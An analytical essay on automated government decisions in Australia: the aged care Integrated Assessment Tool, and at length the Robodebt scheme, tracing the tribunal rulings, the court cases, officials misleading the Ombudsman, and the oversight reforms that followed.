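In Australia's aged care system, assessors collect extensive evidence but have no power to override an algorithm's funding decision. Since 1 November 2025, the government has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much funded care older people receive at home under a programme called Support at Home. According to Aged Care Guide, a trained assessor visits or calls the person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns a funding classification.

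The tool assigns one of eight levels of ongoing support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says it is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025). Robodebt was also rule-based.

Assessors had expected to have more say. Under the department's May 2025 guide, they could accept or adjust the tool's results. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that a Senate inquiry had heard the government decided to remove the power to adjust results in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the guide still described that power about a year after the decision.

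The government says that people still make the decisions. According to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates approve access to services and decide each person's classification. They rely on the information that assessors collect, but the law requires them to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026).

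The assessor supplies the input and an official formally makes the decision, but this does not answer the critics. The prescribed method determines the result, and naming the official as the decision-maker does not give them any discretion over it.

DHS's Robodebt calculation conflicted with the Social Security Act, whereas the aged care rules themselves prescribe how to classify people. The tool's result can therefore be lawful and still give someone less help than they need. For the same reason, an instruction from the department might not be enough to restore the override, and the government might have to change the rules.

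Making the tool's result binding can make funding more consistent and easier to budget for, since two assessors may judge the same person differently and some may be more generous than others. But consistency does not help someone whose circumstances the questions fail to capture. The department could let assessors override the result with a short reason, then compare their records to identify those who are unusually generous or strict.

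By mid-June 2026, people had requested 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, according to HelloCare (2026). That number indicates dissatisfaction but doesn't measure how many classifications were wrong, since some people will have challenged correct decisions and others will have accepted wrong ones. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reported that the tool had assessed some people as needing less support than they were already receiving.

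A formal review could take up to 90 days, even if the only problem was a wrong entry. In June the department began letting assessors reopen completed assessments to correct genuine errors. If the corrected assessment produces a different funding level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two results (HelloCare, 2026). Assessors still cannot override the classification.

The change helps when an assessor has entered something incorrectly, but not when every answer is right and the resulting level is still too low. The assessor can then either leave the person with too little help or change a truthful answer to get a higher level. Changing answers would also corrupt the records the department needs to improve the tool.

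An appeal may not solve the problem either. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), in some automated government programmes a departmental reviewer or the tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If the inputs were correct the first time, a fixed rule will give the same answer.

Outside pressure led to two examinations of the tool. In April 2026 the Ombudsman decided to investigate it, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In early June Health Minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review, but it excluded human oversight of Support at Home decisions (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). Meanwhile, an opposition senator proposed a bill to restore the override.

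Leaving the override out of the review makes it harder to find out whether the tool works. Assessors meet the people it classifies, so their disagreements with the tool could show which needs the questions miss and which funding levels are set too low. Without an override, the department has to rely mainly on corrected entries and formal complaints, and many frail older people who receive too little care will never complain.

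## Giving people reasons and learning from their appeals

Most people with a Robodebt never had an officer examine their case, so their main protection was the right to appeal, which very few used. About one debt in 2,000 reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Carney had earlier ruled on some of the debts as a member of the tribunal. People who did appeal often won, but the Department of Human Services kept averaging everyone else's income.

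### What recipients could see

DHS sent its first letter to the postal address it had on file or to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal. The debts went back several years, and many former recipients had moved or stopped checking the account. The letter did not include a telephone number for the compliance team. DHS then sent a debt notice without explaining how it had calculated the debt, according to the Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times.

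That omission made a false debt very hard to dispute. The claimant in the earlier worked example lost a job halfway through the year and was billed $6,435. They couldn't see the mistake without knowing that DHS had counted $1,000 as income in fortnights when they earned nothing. One line explaining this would have let them reply that the job ended in December. Instead, they could only check the annual total, find it correct and perhaps conclude that the debt was correct too.

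People who really had been overpaid were not much better off, because they could not find out how much they owed or why. The Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to disprove the debt.

Carney connects the small number of appeals with research on "administrative burden", the effort and stress of dealing with a government programme. People have to learn the rules, comply with them and cope with the strain, all of which is harder for those with less money, confidence or experience of bureaucracy. Researchers have measured these burdens in Australians' access to welfare payments but not yet in their access to appeals, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

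DHS did try to identify people who might need help, using markers on their files called vulnerability indicators. But it decided that the markers for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant to these reviews. For at least part of the Scheme, it offered help from staff only to people with a current marker, not to those whose files showed only earlier ones.

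Many recipients told the Commission that being wrongly accused had caused them severe and lasting distress. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence about how the Scheme had affected their sons. The Commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a 2017 letter, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia could not say how many, and the Commission accepted that nobody could reliably collect such figures.

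### Deanna Amato's debt

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, had received a student payment called Austudy in 2012. DHS later sent a letter about her income to an old address, as her lawyers recount in Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). When she did not reply, DHS used averaged tax data to raise a debt of $2,754 and charged her a penalty. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Carney (2019).

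Amato went to court in June. That September the government reduced the debt to $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The original demand was more than 1,800 times that amount. She did not know about the debt before she lost her refund, so she had no chance to dispute it first.

### What the tribunal decided

Before appealing to the tribunal, a recipient had to go through two reviews inside DHS, first by the original decision-maker and then by a more independent official called an authorised review officer. The law required only the second review. Carney adds that DHS sometimes refused or delayed making the formal decision a recipient needed to go to the tribunal.

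According to Commission figures reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the AAT was not satisfied that a debt was accurate in 431 cases going back to 2016, because DHS had used averaging. It accepted averaging in another 114, so averaging failed in 79 per cent of these decisions. On these figures, the share of debts that reached the tribunal was probably nearer one in 1,500 than one in 2,000. Carney counts about 210 decisions that ruled the debts unlawful, which is probably a narrower category.

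Carney made one of the most important rulings himself, on 8 March 2017. He concluded that averaged tax data was not enough to prove an overpayment, and therefore could not create a debt in law. He set the debt aside and directed DHS to recalculate it from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. A DHS lawyer found no legal error in the ruling and advised that there were no grounds for appeal, and a more senior lawyer agreed.

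Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, sent summaries of such cases to Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, in April and May 2017. The May version included Carney's ruling, with a note that there were no grounds to appeal. Bundy told the Commission she had never read the ruling. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she explains that her branch could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a reasonable explanation for most decisions, but this was one of the few cases her branch had picked out and summarised. Bundy accepted that by not appealing, DHS had in effect admitted the ruling was correct.

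### What DHS should have done with the rulings

DHS generally followed the tribunal's orders in the individual case by obtaining other evidence and correcting that person's debt, but it kept using the same method for everyone else. Carney calls this refusal to apply a ruling's reasoning to other cases "administrative non-acquiescence".

The Social Security (Administration) Act required the secretary of DSS to apply government policy with due regard to relevant AAT decisions. This did not let one tribunal member change policy for the whole country, and the government could appeal to the tribunal's second tier if it thought a first-tier ruling was wrong. DHS had also agreed to refer a ruling to DSS if it involved a significant legal error or policy issue, or was likely to attract attention from the media or Parliament. Under their joint litigation principles, the departments were to consider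 whether an important point of law needed clarifying. The Commission concluded that the averaging cases met these criteria. DHS should have referred them instead of disregarding them and continuing to average.

Secrecy made the rulings easier to ignore. The first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas a second-tier appeal would have been public. A recipient preparing an appeal could not find out that others had won on the same argument. Tribunal members generally did not know how many of their colleagues had rejected averaging, or that DHS had let those rulings stand. The government must act as a "model litigant", which includes helping the tribunal reach the right decision. The Commission found that DHS had breached this duty by not telling the AAT about the earlier rulings.

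DHS felt free to reject the rulings against averaging because tribunal members did not all agree. But the 114 decisions that accepted averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful, so they gave DHS only weak support. The disagreement was also a good reason to seek an authoritative answer.

Another explanation was that an appeal would put a welfare recipient through a second hearing. That burden is real, but the Commission doubted that it was the true reason. A DHS lawyer considering an appeal against a ruling of 4 May 2018 warned that appealing would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the online system, and DSS dropped the appeal.

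Carney's term at the tribunal ended in September 2017, after almost 40 years' service, and the government did not renew it. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that anyone had blocked the renewal to prevent scrutiny of the Scheme. Leaving allowed Carney to criticise the Scheme publicly. He told The Canberra Times that he would otherwise probably have resigned the following March or April to do so.

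### The two Federal Court cases

On 4 February 2019, Ms Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and DHS recalculated it five days later. DHS avoided a ruling on averaging by reducing the debt to nil instead of defending the method before a judge. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, the Commission called the government's behaviour disingenuous but did not find that Renee Leon, then the DHS secretary, had acted in bad faith. Leon had followed her officials' advice.

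Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, filed her case on 6 June. The government again tried to avoid a ruling, but the case continued after her debt fell to $1.48. On 11 October, following the Solicitor-General's advice, a barrister told DHS that it had no properly arguable defence and should make every effort to settle. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) is dated 7 November, twelve days before the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

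The hearing was due in early December. On 25 November the government conceded by letter that the debt was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. Two days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to, including a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position. The court said there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched Amato's real income. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. This means that the evidence could not support the conclusion.

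The government had agreed to the orders, so the two sides never argued the point before a judge. But the declaration was public, and its reasoning applied to anyone whose debt was based on no better evidence. Carney had reached the same conclusion in private 32 months earlier.

### How corrected cases hid a common fault

Someone reading the appeal files one at a time would have seen a department that corrected its mistakes. A manager who judged the system by its total losses at the tribunal would have thought it almost perfect, because the tribunal rejected averaging in 431 cases, about 0.05 per cent of the 794,000 debts that Carney says were unfounded.

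That figure mostly reflects how few people appealed. Each successful appeal also meant that someone with the knowledge and determination to contest a debt no longer had one, and the people who still had debts were less likely to try. If DHS had recorded why it lost appeals as well as how many it lost, it would have found the same reason hundreds of times.

The Commission noted that each death may have prompted an internal DHS review of that person's case, but none led to a substantive review of the Scheme. In one case, DHS had known since September 2015 that the man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Its investigation considered only whether staff had followed procedure, and missed that his file should have carried a vulnerability indicator.

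### From a debt notice to a review of the whole system

The Royal Commission made recommendations about most stages of this process. An agency could combine them with a few additions:

1. Consult the main advocacy groups before changing the social security system (12.3). By December 2016, three months after the full online release, the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister about averaging, the penalty, the difficulty of finding old records and debt collection without warning. DHS could have heard all this before launch.

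2. Make sure the person has received the notice before raising a debt. None of the recommendations expressly requires this. If nobody replies, a staff member should look for a current address, perhaps through the tax office or a recent employer.

3. Show the person their own calculation. Recommendation 17.1 asks departments to explain on their websites, in plain language, how an automated process works. Amato would also have needed to see the income that DHS had assumed for each fortnight, where the figure came from and whether it was an estimate.

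4. Give the name or telephone number of someone who can open the file and change the result. Recommendation 17.1 also calls for a clear path to review. The notice should therefore count as the formal decision that allows an appeal, so that the agency cannot block one by delay.

5. Stop collecting the money while the person disputes the debt. Recommendation 18.1 asks for this, unless a law expressly allows collection to continue, and says people should have a proper chance to challenge a debt before it goes to collectors. The pause should cover tax refunds as well.

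6. Publish first-tier decisions that reach significant legal conclusions or affect policy (20.4), without the applicant's name. The tribunal should choose which ones, since the agency that lost has a reason to consider a ruling unimportant.

7. Send important rulings to senior officials in both departments (20.1), including the DSS secretary (20.3), and train the lawyers who advise on them (20.2).

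The last step would not have been enough in 2017, when Bundy's summaries reached the chief counsel and nothing happened. Senior officials should be required to act on the rulings they receive. When a tribunal rejects the method behind a debt, the agency should have a short, fixed time to decide whether to appeal or stop using the method altogether. A lawyer from outside the programme should advise on the choice, and the agency should publish its decision.

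This lets a single tribunal member halt a national programme, perhaps by mistake, but the agency could appeal a mistaken ruling. It would lose little by pausing similar debts in the meantime, since it could collect them later if it won. To address the concern about putting a vulnerable person through another hearing, it could also pay the recipient's legal costs and promise not to reinstate the debt whatever the result.

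The agency should also look for errors before anyone appeals. It can regularly check a random sample of unchallenged debts against payslips. If one debt in ten were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one error. These checks would also cover people who never open the letter.

### The new tribunal and the restored council

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. It can publish anonymised reasons for important decisions, and its president can send a significant case to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel. Most other members must take the panel's rulings into account. The president must also tell ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases.

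In 2024 the government restored the council, an advisory body on administrative law, in line with recommendation 20.5. The council can inquire into systemic problems. When the tribunal refers a problem, the agency has three months to report to the council on what it has done about it, and the council includes these reports in its annual report. According to Carney, the council also completed a statement in 2026 on how agencies should implement court and tribunal decisions.

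These powers address much of what went wrong with the AAT rulings. The president could have used them to refer averaging in 2017 and publish the decisions, whatever DHS wanted. But the tribunal has to choose to use them. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Most cases probably raise no new legal question, so publishing a small share is not necessarily a bad sign. However, the public can no longer attend second-tier social security hearings, which were open at the AAT, so outsiders are less likely to hear about an important ruling if the tribunal doesn't publish it.

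In the first referral, in December 2024, the president notified the council about income apportionment, the other unlawful calculation that Centrelink had used for years. The tribunal had recognised a problem that went well beyond one case, but the council decided in March 2025 not to investigate. The department had already paused recovery of the affected debts. Agencies must report what they have done, but nothing guarantees that they will fix the problem. The British government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after rulings on a similar fault in how the benefit counted wages, partly because a rebuild would cost too much.

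A tribunal also sees only the problems that people bring to it. From April 2022, another Australian system automatically cancelled jobseekers' payments in ways that did not match the law. Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected nor referred the problem, and that the department responsible eventually paused the cancellations itself. He considers the new powers necessary but quite insufficient, because so few wrong decisions reach review. The government has kept the internal reviews that come before an appeal, and Services Australia allows itself 49 days to complete one.

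## Giving outside watchdogs the evidence they need

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a programme on its own initiative, even if few of the people affected appeal. Macdonald recounts that in January 2017 Louise Macleod, who ran the office's social services branch, proposed investigating Robodebt because of press coverage and feedback from outside groups. The office's report came out in April and helped ministers defend the Scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, the Royal Commission thought effective scrutiny at this point might have made it untenable to continue the Scheme.

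### What the Ombudsman asked for

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) reproduces much of the correspondence. The office asked about the Scheme's legal basis four times in six weeks.

| Date in 2017 | What the Ombudsman's office wanted to know | What the departments supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 January | Which legal provisions the Scheme used | DSS gave an overview and did not mention its 2014 legal advice |
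| By 24 January | DHS's legal advice on the OCI | Advice on the online process, but none on averaging |
| 19 February | DSS's authority for averaging, with any legal advice about it | The 2017 advice only |
| 24 February | DSS's advice that the measure needed legislation, with related notes and emails | The 2014 and 2017 advices, with a false explanation |

The request of 19 February covered advice received "either in the past or in the context of the OCI". Robert Hurman, a DSS official preparing the reply, planned to send only the 2017 advice. Anne Pulford, the lawyer who had written it, told him that the request also covered the 2014 advice. Hurman disagreed, because Macleod had introduced her request by asking about averaging as a last resort. Pulford's manager replied that Macleod's reason for asking could not narrow the plain meaning of her request, but the lawyers left the decision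 to the policy staff.

Hurman and his manager, Russell de Burgh, then agreed to send both advices. Hurman asked Pulford for a paragraph on why the two "appear different but don't contradict each other", which she supplied. At 11 am on 23 February he circulated a draft reply that included both. By 3:35 that afternoon, the version sent to Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary, contained only the 2017 advice. Wilson approved it 35 minutes later, and DSS sent it to the Ombudsman at 4:21.

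DHS had already given the Ombudsman the February 2015 Executive Minute, which recorded DSS's view that the measure needed legislation. The day after receiving DSS's incomplete reply, Macleod quoted that passage and asked for the advice behind it. If she had relied on DSS alone, she might not have known to ask for it.

### The explanation of 1 March

DSS now had to explain why it had changed its position on legislation. In his first draft, Hurman wrote that it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had later amended it. He told the NACC that he had no personal knowledge of these events.

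Catherine Halbert, the senior manager whose group had recently taken over compliance policy, replied that she thought both things had happened. A colleague of Hurman's then rewrote the draft to say as fact that DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account and "made adjustments to the process". It also now said that DSS was satisfied the system met legislative requirements. Wilson asked only that "smoothing" be changed to "apportioning". DSS sent the explanation that afternoon, with both advices in a single document.

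DHS had changed the description it gave Cabinet but not the design. DSS also said in its explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The instructions DSS gave its lawyers in 2014 would have shown that this was untrue. Macleod's request for related notes and emails covered those instructions, but DSS did not send them. The Royal Commission alleged in its sealed chapter that Wilson had been involved in a deliberate decision to withhold them.

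### The findings on Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert

The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson and Halbert had both set out to mislead the Ombudsman, and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and by making statements in the second that she knew were misleading. These included the claim that DHS had revised its use of averaging. The NACC classed this as serious corrupt conduct but, as with Mark Withnell, did not refer her for prosecution. It found no corrupt conduct by Halbert.

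The evidence differs most on what each woman knew about 2015. Wilson was the deputy secretary when DSS stopped objecting. She said she believed at the time that DHS had accepted DSS's reservations about averaging. On 15 January 2017, the day before the first meeting with the Ombudsman's office, DHS told her that it was averaging as a last resort, which she said surprised her. The explanation she approved six weeks later contradicted her own recollection by saying that DSS had withdrawn its objection because DHS had modified its use of averaging.

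The Royal Commission did not accept that Wilson had learned of the averaging so late. It was satisfied that she had attended a presentation in March 2016 where DHS slides disclosed it. It also concluded that she had decided to withhold the 2014 advice. Wilson could not recall who had made that decision and said it might have been her or Halbert. Pulford wrote in an email on 28 February 2017 that the decision had been made "at Deputy Secretary level", which was Wilson's rank.

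Halbert had less information. She had stood in for Wilson for about two weeks in early 2015, when she passed DSS's objections to DHS, but had no further involvement until compliance policy moved to her group three weeks before Christmas 2016. She found the 2014 advice in the files but nothing to explain why DSS had stopped relying on it. She called Paul McBride, who had managed the area, but he said he could not remember. Murray Kimber gave her the best account she could get. He searched his old emails and reported that DHS had promised not to change how it calculated overpayments. DHS had made that promise in 2015, when Withnell misled DSS, and DSS included it in its answer to the Ombudsman two years later.

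Halbert's conduct is open to criticism. She had read the 2014 advice and knew that DHS was averaging, and in her email she turned Hurman's open question into an answer she had not been able to verify. But in the same email she told Hurman that the explanation was true and offered to speak to the Ombudsman's office herself. That is hard to reconcile with an intention to deceive, which makes the NACC's distinction between the two women persuasive.

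### How DHS worked on the report

DHS, meanwhile, was trying to influence the report's text. On 30 January Macleod sent DHS an outline with the office's first observations and recommendations, and invited comments. Michael Robinson, who handled DHS's dealings with the Ombudsman, told colleagues that this was a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He explained that the office was short of time, so it could paste in whatever wording DHS supplied.

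Jonathan Hutson, a deputy secretary, wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He objected even to the words "improve" and "clarify", because they implied that something was wrong. Malisa Golightly, who ran the Scheme, complained that the investigators had relied on newspapers and said they should keep to their remit. Jason Ryman, who had helped design the Scheme, recalled working through the response with Hutson and Golightly in a meeting that lasted into the early hours of 3 February.

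An agency should have a chance to correct factual errors before an investigator publishes. DHS treated this step as a negotiation, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone in the Ombudsman's office had told DHS that it wasn't one.

DHS also held back legal advice from the Ombudsman. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's requests covered two pieces of advice DHS lawyers wrote in January 2017, and that chief counsel Annette Musolino took no steps to make sure the Ombudsman's office received them.

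### What the 2017 report concluded

The report criticised DHS's planning and its communication with recipients and staff. It said the system could calculate a debt correctly if recipients collected their income records and entered them properly. It also called the debts accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time of the decision. By that standard, the false $6,435 bill in the earlier worked example would have been accurate.

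The Ombudsman did not decide whether averaging was lawful, but its report included, as an appendix, a letter in which DSS secretary Finn Pratt said the system was operating in line with legislative requirements. Pratt had not checked this and did not know about the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission thought the Ombudsman had placed substantial weight on the letter.

Readers could easily mistake Pratt's view for the Ombudsman's. Even the NACC wrote in its 2026 summary of events that the Ombudsman had determined that the OCI complied with legislative requirements. But the Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to examine whether the OCI complied.

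Both departments kept citing the report, including Pratt's assurance, to defend the Scheme. Alan Tudge, then Human Services minister, used the report's wording to deflect criticism, although he knew it did not answer the main objections. His successor, Michael Keenan, also relied on it. DHS had told him that the Ombudsman had endorsed the Scheme's ability to determine debts accurately, but a close reading of the report would not have supported that claim.

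The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. It had given the Scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and a defence against its critics.

### The section removed in 2019

In October 2018 the Ombudsman's office began checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations. By then Peter Hanks had argued in a lecture that the Scheme was illegal, and Terry Carney had made a similar case in a published article. In February 2019 the new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent DHS a draft report, Part 4 of which dealt with the Scheme's legality.

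Ms Masterton had just challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Renee Leon, the DHS secretary, met Manthorpe on 1 March and asked him to remove Part 4. On 8 March she wrote that commenting on legality could influence the court, and that the legal position was "not uncertain". According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, there is evidence that she had agreed the day before to seek the Australian Government Solicitor's advice on DHS's prospects in the case. Manthorpe told her on 13 March he had removed Part 4.

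That advice, which supported Masterton's case, reached Leon on 27 March. Two days later Manthorpe sent her an advance copy of the final report, and she did not correct what she had told him. The Royal Commission found that her statement about the legal position was misleading and that the concern about the court was not genuine.

An ombudsman has good reason to avoid telling a court how to decide a case, but Manthorpe could still have reported that the question was disputed and before the Federal Court. Without Part 4, the report gave the public no sign that the office had doubts.

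### Two regulators that did not press

In early 2017, the Office of Legal Services Coordination formed a preliminary view that the dispute over averaging was significant enough for the departments to report. It had no power to compel a report, and it dropped the matter after a telephone call in which, by its officer's account, Musolino said there were no legal issues. The officer agreed that an email confirming the conversation would have taken two minutes. The office also did not question DSS, whose lawyers would have found it hard to deny having any relevant advice.

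The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, had more power. It received $4.7 million over four years to oversee a related data-matching programme and conducted three privacy assessments relevant to Robodebt. Two concerned how securely Services Australia and the tax office handled the data. The regulator could compel documents and make enforceable rulings in an investigation but not in an assessment, and it never opened an investigation.

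The regulator said it preferred to educate agencies and help them comply voluntarily. That approach may suit an agency that wants to fix a mistake, but DHS was publicly defending its method. The Royal Commission called the approach "too muted" and the assessments "of little real consequence".

### Deception and the Ombudsman's own choices

The departments' deception weakened the Ombudsman's oversight of the Scheme. If DSS had admitted on 1 March that DHS had never changed the design, the Ombudsman would have known that the 2014 advice applied to a running programme, and Pratt could not have credibly written that the Scheme met legislative requirements.

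But by that afternoon the office had the 2015 minute and both pieces of legal advice, more than most outsiders ever saw. An investigator could have reported that DSS's own lawyers had given conflicting answers without knowing which was right.

Section 9 of the Ombudsman Act allowed the office to compel documents and answers, and the Royal Commission thought such obvious gaps might have justified using that power. The office could also have obtained its own legal advice, referred a question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, or recommended that DHS refer one. The Royal Commission found, in a passage quoted by The Canberra Times, that Glenn took none of the possible steps to resolve the question. His staff had drafted text on legality, but he left it out of the report.

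Deception therefore explains much of the false reassurance about the law, but the Ombudsman chose to publish without raising the legal question. The office was also responsible for its finding on accuracy, which it reached after examining the system's rules. Those rules were enough to reveal the flaw in averaging.

The Ombudsman's office took a mild approach because it normally gets results through cooperation. The Royal Commission accepted this reason but thought agencies would be less likely to misbehave if they knew the Ombudsman was prepared to take a stand.

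### What an auditor needs

Anyone who audits an automated system needs the relevant documents, independent legal advice, access to the rules and individual cases, and control of the final report. The Royal Commission's five recommendations about the Ombudsman only partly meet these needs.

| What the auditor needs | What the recommendations add | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All relevant documents | A legal duty on agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to assist (21.1), and oversight of replies by the agency's lawyers (21.3) | A rule for when the auditor must use its compulsory powers |
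| Independent legal advice | Powers to refer questions, or recommend referral, to the new tribunal (21.5) | A duty to obtain an outside opinion when legality is in doubt |
| The rules and individual cases | Reasonable facilities for investigators working on the agency's premises (21.2) | A requirement to recalculate a sample of decisions from the original evidence |
| Control of the report | A log of communications with the agency (21.4) | A limit on what the agency may ask to change |

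The events of February 2017 are a useful test of recommendations 21.1 and 21.3. DSS's lawyers believed both advices should go to the Ombudsman, but told Hurman the choice was his. If they had overseen the reply and had a legal duty to assist, they would have had much stronger grounds to insist. But the same lawyers supplied the paragraph claiming the advices were consistent, so their oversight might not have stopped the misleading explanation. An auditor should ask for the instructions given for each advice and interview the person who wrote it.

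A sample of debts and the matching payslips would probably have helped the Ombudsman's staff more than better facilities. DHS had already planned for them to work in one of its buildings, alongside its own auditors. The referral powers would not have been enough either, because the Ombudsman had them in 2017 and did not use them.

The NACC reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. This implies that Parliament has enacted recommendation 21.1, because a statutory duty to assist requires legislation. The NACC's statement does not clearly cover the other four recommendations. The Ombudsman can keep the log without a change in the law, and its internal plan, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), set out actions on all five in the month the Royal Commission reported.

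The remaining gaps require rules about how the auditor uses its powers. If a reply is incomplete or conflicts with another document, the auditor should compel the agency to produce the missing evidence, and should check one agency's answers against the other's files. It should let the agency correct factual errors in the draft if the agency provides evidence, but should not accept the agency's proposed wording for the audit's conclusions. It should publish the agency's comments and any resulting changes to the draft.

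Auditors should state in their reports whether they found the system lawful, found it unlawful or did not decide. If the Ombudsman had written in April 2017 that the office had not decided, and that DSS held conflicting advice, ministers could not have used the report as proof that the Scheme was lawful.

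## Responding to warnings and answering for the result

The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned Robodebt or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality became apparent. DHS instead kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019. When faults accumulated in the new online system in 2016, the pressure to deliver savings meant it was "never an option to stop", according to the Attorney-General's Department summary.

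### What the government knew by early 2017

By the end of March 2017, people in government had all of this information:

| Warning | Date | Who had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In tests, averaged debts differed from manually calculated ones in just over 95 per cent of cases | 2014 | DHS |
| Averaging might not be consistent with the Act | Late 2014 | DSS lawyers and policy staff |
| About 60 per cent of people in the pilot did not respond | Mid-2015 | DHS compliance managers |
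| The Australian Council of Social Service objected to averaging and to making recipients disprove debts | December 2016 | Tudge |
| A DHS lawyer called the arguments for averaging weak | 10 January 2017 | DHS lawyers |
| A Centrelink whistleblower described errors that produced false debts | January 2017 | Tudge and Campbell |
| The public sector union wrote that DHS was issuing debts without proof | 19 January 2017 | Campbell |
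| DHS had averaged the income of 76 per cent of people subject to the online system | Late January 2017 | DHS |
| A tribunal member ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt | 8 March 2017 | DHS lawyers |

The whistleblower also said, in a passage reproduced by Self Employed Australia, that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence DHS already held. That claim alone was reason to recalculate a sample of debts from payslips.

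The legal warnings were scattered across two departments, and Tudge may not have seen them. But the Commission found that he knew the Scheme was producing inaccurate debts, including through averaging. He did not order a comprehensive review.

### What the ministers did

Christian Porter was Minister for Social Services and also stood in for Tudge at Human Services in late 2016 and early 2017. He knew that the Scheme averaged income, though he may not have fully understood the online process. He did not know what the NPP said, but satisfied himself that the Scheme was lawful based on his general knowledge of how Cabinet proposals are prepared. The Commission thought he could not rationally have been satisfied on that basis. According to The New Daily (2023), the Commission also found that he misled the public about complaints, fairness and lawfulness. The Commission said the Scheme would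 probably have ended if he had promptly asked his department for advice on its legal basis.

That is plausible only if he had asked early. On 18 January DSS staff requested the new legal advice that wrongly defended averaging as a last resort. A minister who asked a month later might have received only that advice. He would have had to ask for everything the department's lawyers had written on averaging to find the problem.

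Tudge was more involved. After he returned from leave in early January, he regularly asked DHS for information, though some of what he received was inaccurate. He made changes that probably helped some recipients, but would not consider changing the basic method. The Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but concluded from his communications with the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, that much of his motive was to spare the government embarrassment.

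He said Cabinet had made the decisions and he had no authority to overturn them, as The New Daily (2023) reported from the hearings. The Commission accepted that he believed this, but said he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to the responsible senior minister. His argument is also weak because DHS had told Cabinet in 2015 that the measure would not change how it calculated overpayments. A minister who stopped averaging would therefore have been holding DHS to what Cabinet had approved.

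By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two recipients had died by suicide and that their families considered the Scheme a factor. The Commission found that he still did not examine whether the Scheme was harming vulnerable people so badly that it should end.

### Using recipients' files against critics

When the whistleblower's account reached Tudge on 10 January, he dictated a response for the journalist in less than 15 minutes. The response did not address the incorrect debts. Tudge's office also began to answer critics with information from their own files, some of which went to journalists. The New Daily's *‘Shut this story down’* (2023) reports that Rachelle Miller, then Tudge's media adviser, told the Commission he had asked for the files of recipients who appeared in news stories.

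According to Commission findings reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices, Tudge's office and DHS both released information about a named person who had written an opinion piece about a Centrelink debt that Robodebt had not raised. The office also supplied material for an article in The Australian on 26 January. Tudge discussed the "significant story" on radio that day without disclosing that it came from his office.

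Tudge replied that the purpose was to "correct the record", though he conceded that, in hindsight, the information should have come from the department. A minister may need to correct a false story, but Tudge's office looked for "legitimate debts", preferably large ones, and did not publicise cases where DHS had been wrong. Miller said that fewer people then spoke to the media, "which was the intention". The Commission called Tudge's use of the information an abuse of power.

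The strategy also damaged oversight by discouraging people from telling their stories to the media. News coverage was one of the few ways left for ministers to learn what the system was doing, because DHS had no reliable internal measure of false debts, few people appealed, and the tribunal's first-tier rulings were private.

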